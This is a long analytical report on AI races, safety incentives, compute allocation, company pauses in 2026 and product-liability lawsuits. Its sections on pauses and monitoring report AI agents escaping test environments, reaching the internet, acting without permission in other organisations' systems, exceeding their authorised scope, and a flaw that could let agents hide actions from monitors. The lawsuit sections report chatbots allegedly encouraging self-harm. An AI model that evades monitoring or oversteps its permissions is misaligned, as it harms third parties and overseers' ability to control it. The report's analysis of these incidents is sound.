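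Regulation could also hurt smaller rivals, because a rule with a high fixed cost favours companies that are already large. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, well under 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue but more than most start-ups could pay. A legal requirement might cost much less than this contract, and Amodei's proposal targets frontier developers, not every company with an AI product.

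Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) argues that Anthropic's promise on one of the three steps, letting evaluators in without waiting for its rivals, is credible because it requires a real sacrifice. The other two steps also restrict its competitors, so Anthropic could profit from them. The column favors strict containment of AI systems during tests, quick reporting of incidents and full liability for negligent releases instead.

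Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei about the race but doesn't want AI companies to regulate themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. A company that is ahead has more to gain from a freeze than one that is catching up. That is a reason to be suspicious of the details, such as who chooses the evaluators, but it doesn't make the race less dangerous.

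Another critic, Zvi Mowshowitz, thinks Anthropic's strategy speeds up the race it warns about. Anthropic tries to stay at the front to pull other companies towards better practices, but this also makes its rivals go faster. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that the strategy encourages others to copy Anthropic's safety work, but considers even Anthropic's standards far too low to make up for the faster race. Amodei admits the tension and argues that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

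### When the winner takes everything

The best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), assumes that the prize for finishing first is enormous. Several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals the safety level it chose.

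A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe. It gets 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures how much it dislikes losing to that team. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0. So in this model, unlike the two-company game, a careful team can't protect itself from a careless rival.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's skill, including its own. In equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing its choice alone, each chooses a safety level of

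μ / (*n* × *e*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2 and the chance is 80%. A larger number of rivals makes each team less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking a risk that might put it ahead.

Knowing more about competitors can increase the risk. If every team knows the others' skill, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, because the second team could overtake it at any higher level. Most leads are small, so the average risk rises.

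| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows anyone's skill | Chance of disaster if every team knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

AI companies publish test scores with nearly every release, so they have a fairly good idea of who is ahead. But the result is about knowing rivals' abilities, so it isn't an argument against letting evaluators check a company's precautions.

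Either of two changes could prevent a disaster in the model. Two teams choose full safety even with *e* = 1 if skill matters twice as much (μ = 2). They also do so if μ stays at 1 but they care half as much about losing (*e* = 0.5). Zuckerberg and Huang would reject the assumption that precautions always slow a team down. If better alignment makes an agent more useful, as Zuckerberg argues, a team's precautions might help it win.

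Whether the race has a single winner matters just as much. The market for assistants probably doesn't have one, since several companies can sell to millions of people and a lead in quality rarely lasts. The race model fits the development of frontier models better, especially if AI can speed up building its successor. A small lead might then grow until nobody could catch up. Nobody knows whether that will happen, but executives who believe it might will behave as if the prize were very large.

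*To regulate or not* (2019) presents a later model, which also assumes that safe developers are slower but assigns risk only to those who skip precautions. In this model, whether a race needs regulation depends partly on how long it will last and how risky the shortcuts are. In some races, forcing everyone to be safe would hold back work that benefits society. A rule that makes sense for an AI system capable of attacking hospitals could be excessive for an assistant that plans meals.

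Real people may race even when it isn't in their calculated interest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice gave faster progress and a higher immediate payoff but added to the participant's own risk, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants' attitudes to risk didn't fully explain their decisions, which also depended on their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and their fear of falling behind. The result suggests that a larger *h* might not stop a race as reliably as the two-company game implies, although people in a short experiment may behave differently from executives with lawyers and safety teams.

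### Adopting a technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) models how fast to adopt a new technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be dangerous. Society learns over time whether the danger is real. If it is, the damage is greater when more of the economy already depends on the technology. The best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later, as people gain confidence that it is safe. Companies left to themselves would move sooner because they would bear only part of the damage, which is also why they may launch an assistant without four more weeks of testing.

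Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude that if the possible damage from a technology is large and grows with its productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They find that a single rule for all industries helps but usually isn't enough, because a flaw does more damage in some industries than in others. This supports letting people use assistants for calendars long before they use them for bank accounts.

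### Why competition can increase spending on safety

A more recent model gives some support to Zuckerberg's view. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that use it in their own products. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use a chatbot to talk to customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

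The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model. Next, each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own product, perhaps with records of past customer conversations. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^β.

Here *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *a* is the cost per unit with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the extra cost of accidents with the basic amount of training, *n* = 1. The exponent β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. Suppose *a* is $10, *b* is $4 and β is 0.5. The cost is then $14 with *n* = 1, $10.40 with *n* = 100, and $10.04 with *n* = 10,000. Raising *n* from 1 to 100 saves $3.60 per unit, but another hundredfold increase saves only 36 cents more.

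An agency that lowers its costs earns more on each booking and also wins customers from other agencies. Winning those customers adds much less to the industry's total profit, because the other agencies lose them. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. Under Tsoy's formulas, if there are five firms with moderately similar products (0.5 on his scale from 0 to 1) and β = 0.5, each firm has about 76% more effective safety data than would maximise joint profit.

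Adding competitors can also make each firm less careful, because each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety training. In the same example, going from two firms to five reduces the effective amount of safety data behind each firm's product by about 22%, unless the provider does more. So competing firms are more careful than the same firms would be as a cartel, but five competitors can still be less careful than two.

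The provider's training makes the model safer for every firm at once, but the provider gets back only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose a safer model would save five agencies $1 million each, and the training would cost the provider $3 million. If bargaining gives the provider 40% of the savings, it receives $2 million and loses $1 million on the training. The agencies could pay it enough to make the training worthwhile, and they would all be better off. But in Tsoy's model that payment doesn't happen, because each agency negotiates its own fee after the provider has decided how much to spend.

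A provider invests more in safety when it has many customers, since it can collect a little from each of them. In a large enough market, it may do so much safety training that the firms do none of their own. The provider also invests more when it charges a flat subscription fee than when it charges for every token, because a per-token fee makes each sale more expensive for the agency and the bargain less valuable to both sides.

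In this model, a legal minimum level of safety never reduces investment, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms. But if the minimum is too strict, the firms may stop using the provider's AI, or the provider may leave the market. Higher fines raise *b*, the cost of accidents, which makes safety training more worthwhile. Subsidies can increase safety training without reducing profits, but somebody has to pay for them.

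These results cover only part of the dispute. Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the firms money, which is one point Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree about. His main model has only one provider, so it doesn't cover a race between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He also assumes that AI doesn't let any firm drive its rivals out of the market, and he excludes catastrophic risks. Armstrong and colleagues make almost the opposite assumptions, which helps explain why competition looks so much worse in their model.

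Instinct is the assistant most like the travel agencies, because it builds on another company's model and loses customers if that model misbehaves. Meta both trains the model behind Muse and sells the product, so it benefits from safety training directly, not through fees from other firms. That gives it a stronger reason to prevent faults that Muse's users will notice.

### How a weak rule can backfire

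Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari also study a company that creates a general model and a specialist that adapts it, but with only one specialist and no competitors. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), they find that a weak safety rule for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no rule at all.

Suppose that without any rule the creator does 40 units of safety work and the specialist adds 20, for a total of 60. A new law then requires the specialist's product to reach at least 50, which it already does. Because the creator now knows that the specialist must reach 50, it can cut its own work to 25 and leave the specialist to add the other 25. The product still meets the legal minimum, but its safety has fallen from 60 to 50.

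Laufer and colleagues find that a stronger rule for both companies can leave both better off, because each can then rely on the other to do its part. Tsoy doesn't find the backfiring effect that Laufer and colleagues do, and attributes the difference partly to their simpler assumptions about costs, bargaining and competition. Neither paper's model has been tested on a real AI law. The researchers agree that regulators should look at the company that trains the AI as well as the one that sells the product.

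### Which harms does each argument cover?

Zuckerberg's argument works best for faults that customers notice and dislike, such as a wrong booking. In the two-company game, *v* is large for these faults. Competition should make companies work hard to prevent them, and Tsoy's results suggest that companies might even work harder at this than their joint profit would justify.

His argument is weaker when customers don't notice a fault, such as flattery or sponsored advice, and weaker still when the harm falls on someone else. A fraudster who uses an agent to write convincing messages to pensioners chooses it because it is aligned with him and does exactly what he asks. Only the threat of having to pay for the harm would give the seller a reason to refuse him.

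| Harm | Who suffers | When the user would find out | What competition for customers encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong booking | The user | Within days | More care |
| Flattering advice | The user, and people close to them | Perhaps never | Possibly more flattery |
| An assistant reads a friend's private message | The friend | Usually never | Wider access |
| An agent helps with fraud | A stranger | At once, but the user wanted it | Obedience |
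| A swarm of agents escapes from a test | Anyone online | After the damage | Speed |

Amodei's argument is strongest for the last row. Customers can't reject a model that is still being tested inside a company, and the public may hear about an escape only if the victim or the developer discloses it. One careless company could be enough to cause the damage, even if most of its rivals are careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

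Amodei's plan would do less about the harms in the middle rows. Evaluators who check whether a model might escape human control may not notice that an assistant recommends expensive blenders or reads too much of a friend's mail. Addressing these harms requires privacy law, consumer protection and better ways to measure the quality of advice.

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, describes the underlying problem as a market failure. Developers don't bear the full cost of the harm their systems may do, and competition can push them to spend less on testing so they can release sooner. Developers also know far more about their systems than governments or customers do, so outsiders find it hard to reward careful developers.

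Markets are especially bad at preventing rare disasters, because a careless company can look successful for a long time before one happens. If each careless release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a company that makes 50 of them has about a 60% chance of avoiding one altogether. Until a disaster happens, its customers see no reason to leave, while its more careful rivals have to keep justifying their delays to investors.

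## How do consumer products affect the development of the most capable models?

ChatGPT's customers help pay for OpenAI's research, but serving them takes money, staff and a limited supply of chips that the company could otherwise use to train its next model. Whether popular assistants speed up frontier development depends on which effect is larger.

### Who pays for training

According to its 2025 accounts, OpenAI's revenue from customers covered none of its research costs. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports revenue of $13.07 billion. The cost of revenue, probably largely the cost of running models for customers, was $7.5 billion. Sales and marketing cost $5.73 billion, so the two together slightly exceeded revenue. Investors had to cover the further $19.18 billion spent on research and development.

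ChatGPT still helped, because its popularity attracted those investors, who put in $122 billion in March 2026. They were paying partly for its more than 900 million weekly users, who might one day bring in a lot of money, and partly for the prospect of much more capable AI. Nobody can say how much of the investment was for each.

OpenAI plans for consumers to cover a larger share of its costs. In February, it forecast that consumers would bring in about $150 billion by 2030, more than business subscriptions and sales to developers combined, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. In the same forecasts, OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models, including nearly $440 billion on training.

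OpenAI's spending plans change quickly. It reportedly gave investors a computing target of $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In February it expected to burn $25 billion of cash in 2026. By late 2026 it was on track to burn $45 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). If ChatGPT's revenue is lower than expected, OpenAI will have to raise more money or train less.

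Anthropic has reached the frontier without a large consumer business. It spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending has grown only threefold a year. So frontier training would probably continue without consumer assistants, although OpenAI might have to slow down.

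Meta can pay for frontier models out of its advertising profits. It released one, Muse Wonder, in October, before Muse had earned the company much money. The opinion piece *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) notes that reviewers rated the model among the most capable, and argues that Meta is now strong enough to put pressure on more careful rivals.

### How developers divide their chips

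The best figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) used the prospectus to estimate how the company divided its computing bill. OpenAI's figures are rougher. The row for 2025 compares OpenAI's whole cost of revenue with the $10.59 billion of its research spending that went to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power.

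| Company and period | Serving customers | Training and research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 44% | At least 52%, including internal use |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% | At least 66%, including internal use |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Roughly 41% | Roughly 59% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 forecast to 2030 | About 34% | About 66% |
| Meta | A "significant majority", according to Zuckerberg | The rest |

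Free access to Claude makes up most of the remainder in Anthropic's rows, and it accounted for at most 7% of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026.

In the short term, chip time spent serving customers is unavailable for research. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and treats it as a single pool for all its work. It told investors that customers consistently wanted more than it could supply. OpenAI had the same problem in 2025, when demand for ChatGPT and its other services exceeded expectations and it had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice.

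Over a longer period, customers pay for more chips. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the cost of serving customers grew only about 2.3-fold. Its spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold. The company devoted a larger share of its computing power to research even as it gained customers.

### Safety work needs chips and people too

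In August 2026 OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models during development. This includes chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. If that applies to every job, a team with enough chips for 120 unmonitored jobs can run only 100 monitored ones.

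Safeguards in finished products also use chips. Anthropic developed classifiers, separate models that look for attempts to trick Claude into giving dangerous help. In an early test, they cut the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4% but noticeably increased the computing power needed, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of very capable AI. Fortune reported a year later that the team had never received anything close to that. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He blamed products in general, and his account doesn't show whether the promised computing power went to ChatGPT's users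 or to other research.

There is clearer evidence that a product deadline affected the tests of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched with a new voice assistant in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests finished. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

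OpenAI briefly reversed these priorities in August 2026, when it paused some training of its most capable models and moved resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said that staff could not proceed with their training runs until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

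### Is serving people safer than racing to improve AI?

Zuckerberg thinks the way a company divides its computing power is a safety measure. He recommends committing "the significant majority of compute towards serving people" (Associated Press, 2026) instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. Mathur reported that he wrote that Meta "has made this commitment" and that other companies could too.

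This concern is reasonable, and Amodei shares it, because a fault in one AI system may pass to the next before anyone finds it. Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called racing towards self-improvement "one of the riskiest pathways" to losing control of powerful models, according to Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. Running a consumer assistant, for example to plan someone's holiday, uses chips that could otherwise train its successor. Millions of customers will also complain when an assistant misbehaves, whereas few people see what an agent doing research inside a company does.

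But a company that devotes a small share of its chips to research can still do a lot of it. Suppose one company has 100,000 chips and uses 60% of them, or 60,000, for research. A rival's popular assistant lets it buy 300,000 chips, and it uses 25% of them, or 75,000, for research. The rival meets Zuckerberg's standard and uses more chips to develop its next model.

Meta could keep its commitment and still match what Anthropic was spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That spending was running at about $12 billion a year, and a tenth of the capital spending Meta expects for 2026 would be about $14 billion. The comparison is loose, because capital spending buys machines that last for years and Meta uses many of them for advertising.

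Serving customers can also help AI improve itself. A coding agent that works well for customers can help Anthropic's researchers build the next model, and money from customers pays for improving the agent. The researchers' use of it is an example of internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. Anthropic wrote in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain.

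Anthropic treats using AI to build better AI as central to its business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" on this process, and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus that a future model might soon reach the company's threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Anthropic admitted that it hadn't always noticed such accelerations immediately. It also doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

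Companies can find it hard to monitor the AI agents they use internally. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a 2026 pilot review. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A smaller research budget wouldn't have removed this weakness. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

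Zuckerberg's commitment slows frontier research if a company's supply of chips is fixed, but does much less if serving people brings in money for more chips. A limit on the total computing power used for research, or on how much research AI agents may do without human review, would address the danger he describes more directly. Independent evaluators could check either limit, but they could hardly check a "significant majority" until Meta published a percentage and explained what it counts as serving people.

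### What safety frameworks say about rivals

A safety framework is a company's own set of rules that defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities and lists the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Astra, for example, needed stronger safeguards once it crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

These rules can depend on what competitors do. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would do this only if it first confirmed that the risk had really changed, publicly announced the change to its requirements, judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

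The clause has a sensible purpose. Suppose a rival already sells a model that helps criminals find flaws in hospital software. If OpenAI withholds a similar model, criminals can still use the rival's, while hospitals go without a tool that might have helped them repair the flaws.

But if every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lower everyone's standards. For example, if three companies' safeguards scored 9 out of 10 and a fourth company released a dangerous model with safeguards that scored 5, each of the three could drop to 6 and still be more careful than the fourth. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met its conditions, at a time when it had a commercial reason to decide that it had.

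Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause training from its Responsible Scaling Policy. When it introduced the policy in 2023, the company said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic also argues in the new version that some future safeguards may be impossible unless the whole industry acts together.

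OpenAI's clause applies only after a competitor has released something dangerous. Anthropic can now keep developing its models if a competitor is close behind, which is usually the case at the frontier. Anthropic's new policy also promises a published Risk Report every three to six months and allows for outside review. Outsiders will learn more about the risks, but they can no longer hold the company to its earlier promise.

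OpenAI has since proposed binding its competitors as well. On 1 December it called for shared rules requiring developers to show that their safeguards work before their models pass agreed limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. The proposal doesn't yet specify the limits or how a company would pass the check.

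### What the companies paused in 2026

Both companies held back some work in 2026, mostly after incidents in which models broke out of restricted environments or got into other organisations' systems without permission.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Some research on Astra and cybersecurity stayed paused |
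| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The run went ahead |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | In November it delayed the first stage of training its next model |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Work resumed with internet access blocked |
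| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in late September | It released a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November |

OpenAI's 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gave two reasons for tighter controls: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023.

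During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and tightened its network before resuming training. It said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

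OpenAI kept selling its products during the September pause. It launched Dots, which ran on Astra, two days before its researchers resumed internal work with its most capable models. OpenAI says the pause hurt it competitively, and 11 days is more than a fifth of the typical seven-week lead. But it didn't have to turn customers away, which would have hurt it more.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger case, because OpenAI gave up a release it had planned. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI still had a new product to sell, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as close to the original Astra in performance.

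### Would a stock-market listing make a difference?

OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing to 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Altman defended the delay partly as an act of restraint. He said the company felt very comfortable putting its mission and safety first, Al Bayan reported.

Altman may well have been sincere, but OpenAI had other reasons to wait. Investors had spent weeks worrying about high valuations and heavy spending, and a prospectus would have shown them OpenAI's losses in detail. OpenAI had also raised $122 billion privately, so it didn't urgently need to raise money on the stock market.

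Public shareholders can sell within minutes of bad news, so a company that announces a six-week delay in training may see its share price fall the same day, which matters to employees who own shares. A stock market listing can also fund a lot of frontier research. Anthropic's could raise as much as $100 billion, enough to cover its computing bill for two and a half years at its third-quarter rate.

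Anthropic has tried to protect its managers from some of this pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. On other matters put to shareholders, a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes. But Mowshowitz thinks that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

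A stock market listing also forces a company to disclose more to the public. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Outsiders also know much more about how Anthropic divides its computing power because of the prospectus. They can't check this for OpenAI, which remains private.

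### Why did the companies hold back?

Commercial self-interest could explain much of the restraint. An agent that exceeds its permissions is a bad product as well as a danger to other people. OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might complain or sue. Zuckerberg expects companies to respond to roughly this kind of pressure.

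Fear of regulation is harder to judge. A company that pauses voluntarily can argue that it doesn't need a law to make it careful. But President Trump was arguing against a slowdown in September, so new federal limits didn't look imminent. By December, OpenAI was asking for shared rules, which doesn't fit a simple wish to avoid regulation. A company may, however, want to influence rules it thinks are coming.

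Safety policy probably influenced OpenAI too. The company had defined the Critical threshold before Astra reached it, and tightened its safeguards once Astra did. The September pause ended after tests and repairs, which fits Glaese's earlier description of the policy. Policy and self-interest also overlap, because a company may write careful rules to protect its reputation and then follow them even when they are inconvenient.

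Dated internal records could help separate these motives. If OpenAI made a list of necessary repairs on 20 September and restarted once they were finished, safety requirements determined the length of the pause. If managers first chose 1 October as the restart date and engineers repaired what they could by then, the length depended on the schedule. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit might be able to see such records, but they would need permission to publish their findings.

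A company's reaction to a rival's launch would also be informative, because a company that extends a pause after a competitor releases a better model is accepting a loss. The most convincing evidence would be a pause over a danger that customers would never notice, at a time when no reporter or official was asking about it. Outsiders rarely hear of such a pause unless the company announces it, and announcing it brings the company good publicity.

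## Who makes a company pay when its assistant does harm?

So far, lawsuits have changed AI products more clearly than customers or investors have. But most of these cases are about chatbots that talked to distressed people, and courts have hardly begun to consider assistants that spend money or forward private mail.

### Customers who leave

One of the best-measured customer backlashes against an AI company followed a dispute over military work. On 27 February 2026, hours after the US government cut ties with Anthropic, which wouldn't drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, OpenAI agreed to let the US military use its models on classified networks. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's phone app rose 295% the next day, while downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 51%.

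Uninstalls therefore almost quadrupled, but Sensor Tower didn't give the starting number, and people who delete an app can still use the website. Downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. The effect on total users was small or short-lived, since ChatGPT grew from about 900 million weekly users that winter to more than 1.2 billion by the autumn. OpenAI amended the contract within days to state its limits on domestic surveillance more clearly, but its own employees had also objected, so the change can't be attributed to customers alone.

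WhatsApp had a similar experience in January 2021, when it told people to accept new privacy terms. Many believed, wrongly, that Facebook would be able to read their messages. The rival app Signal gained about 7.5 million installs in five days, about 43 times as many as in the week before. WhatsApp postponed the terms by three months, explained them better and then introduced them. It had about 2 billion users then and more than 3 billion by 2025.

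Customers can still cost a company a lot of money if they stay away. If 1% of ChatGPT's 100 million paying customers left for a year, at $20 a month each, OpenAI would lose $240 million. But both revolts were about a policy that millions of people read about on the same day. Someone whose assistant quietly gives bad advice or leaks a friend's message has no such public event to prompt them to leave.

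### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They say ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. They sued for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

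To prove negligence, the Raines must show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, they would have to show that ChatGPT had a defective design or lacked proper warnings, and that this contributed to their son's death, but they wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

That claim depends on whether a chatbot is a product. Courts developed product liability for things like cars and medicines, and they might treat a conversation as a service, or as expression that the US Constitution protects. A presentation by George Mason University (2026) explains that companies care about the answer because a well-developed and often severe body of law applies to a chatbot if it is a product.

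OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argues that he misused the product, because its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. It also says he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11, years before he started using it. According to Thubron in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. A court could accept that Adam was already ill and still find that OpenAI should have expected distressed teenagers to use ChatGPT.

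The case was still pending in December 2026. In February, a California court had combined the early proceedings of a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Six months later, the judge was still approving the families' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

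OpenAI changed ChatGPT long before any verdict. On the day the Raines sued, it published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, and it added parental controls the following month. It also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, although it relaxed some restrictions on mental health conversations a month later. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the lawsuits, from ChatGPT. The removal is weak evidence that the lawsuits influenced OpenAI, because the company regularly retires old models. The speed of the first changes suggests that the Raines' lawsuit and the publicity around it mattered, but their effects are hard to separate.

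A comparison with copyright suggests that legal risk also influences product design. The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, similarly say that GPT-4o planned how she would stop taking her medicine, and that OpenAI's published rules made copyright a firm limit but gave less weight to guidance on medical advice. Their claims are unproven, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

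US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copies, and publishers can afford to sue. When OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the families of people harmed by an assistant had no claim so well established in law. But copyright is also easier to protect, because software can compare an answer with the text of a known book, whereas a novelist's question about suicide may look much like a request for help.

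### Character.ai runs out of money

Megan Garcia sued Google and the companion app company Character.ai in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had come to believe he was in love with one of Character.ai's chatbots. She said Character.ai had neither alerted her nor offered him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. No jury or appeals court tested this early ruling, because Character.ai and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

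By then Character.ai had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In October 2026 a reporter tried and failed to reproduce the behaviour that Kentucky's attorney general described in a lawsuit, such as encouraging users to starve themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). One reporter's test doesn't prove much, but it fits the idea that the pressure made the app safer.

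Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The lawsuits probably contributed, and the company cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company blamed high development costs, so the bankruptcy doesn't clearly show that courts can put a careless company out of business.

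Character.ai's case shows that a company can run out of money before it has paid for the harm it caused. It has agreed to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash, and to sell Disney a technology licence for $20 million. The total of $44.7 million is less than the lowest estimate of what it owes, $50 million. Anyone who wins a claim against it now may have to share what is left with its other creditors. The earlier settlements were probably worth more to families because Google, which can pay, was also a defendant.

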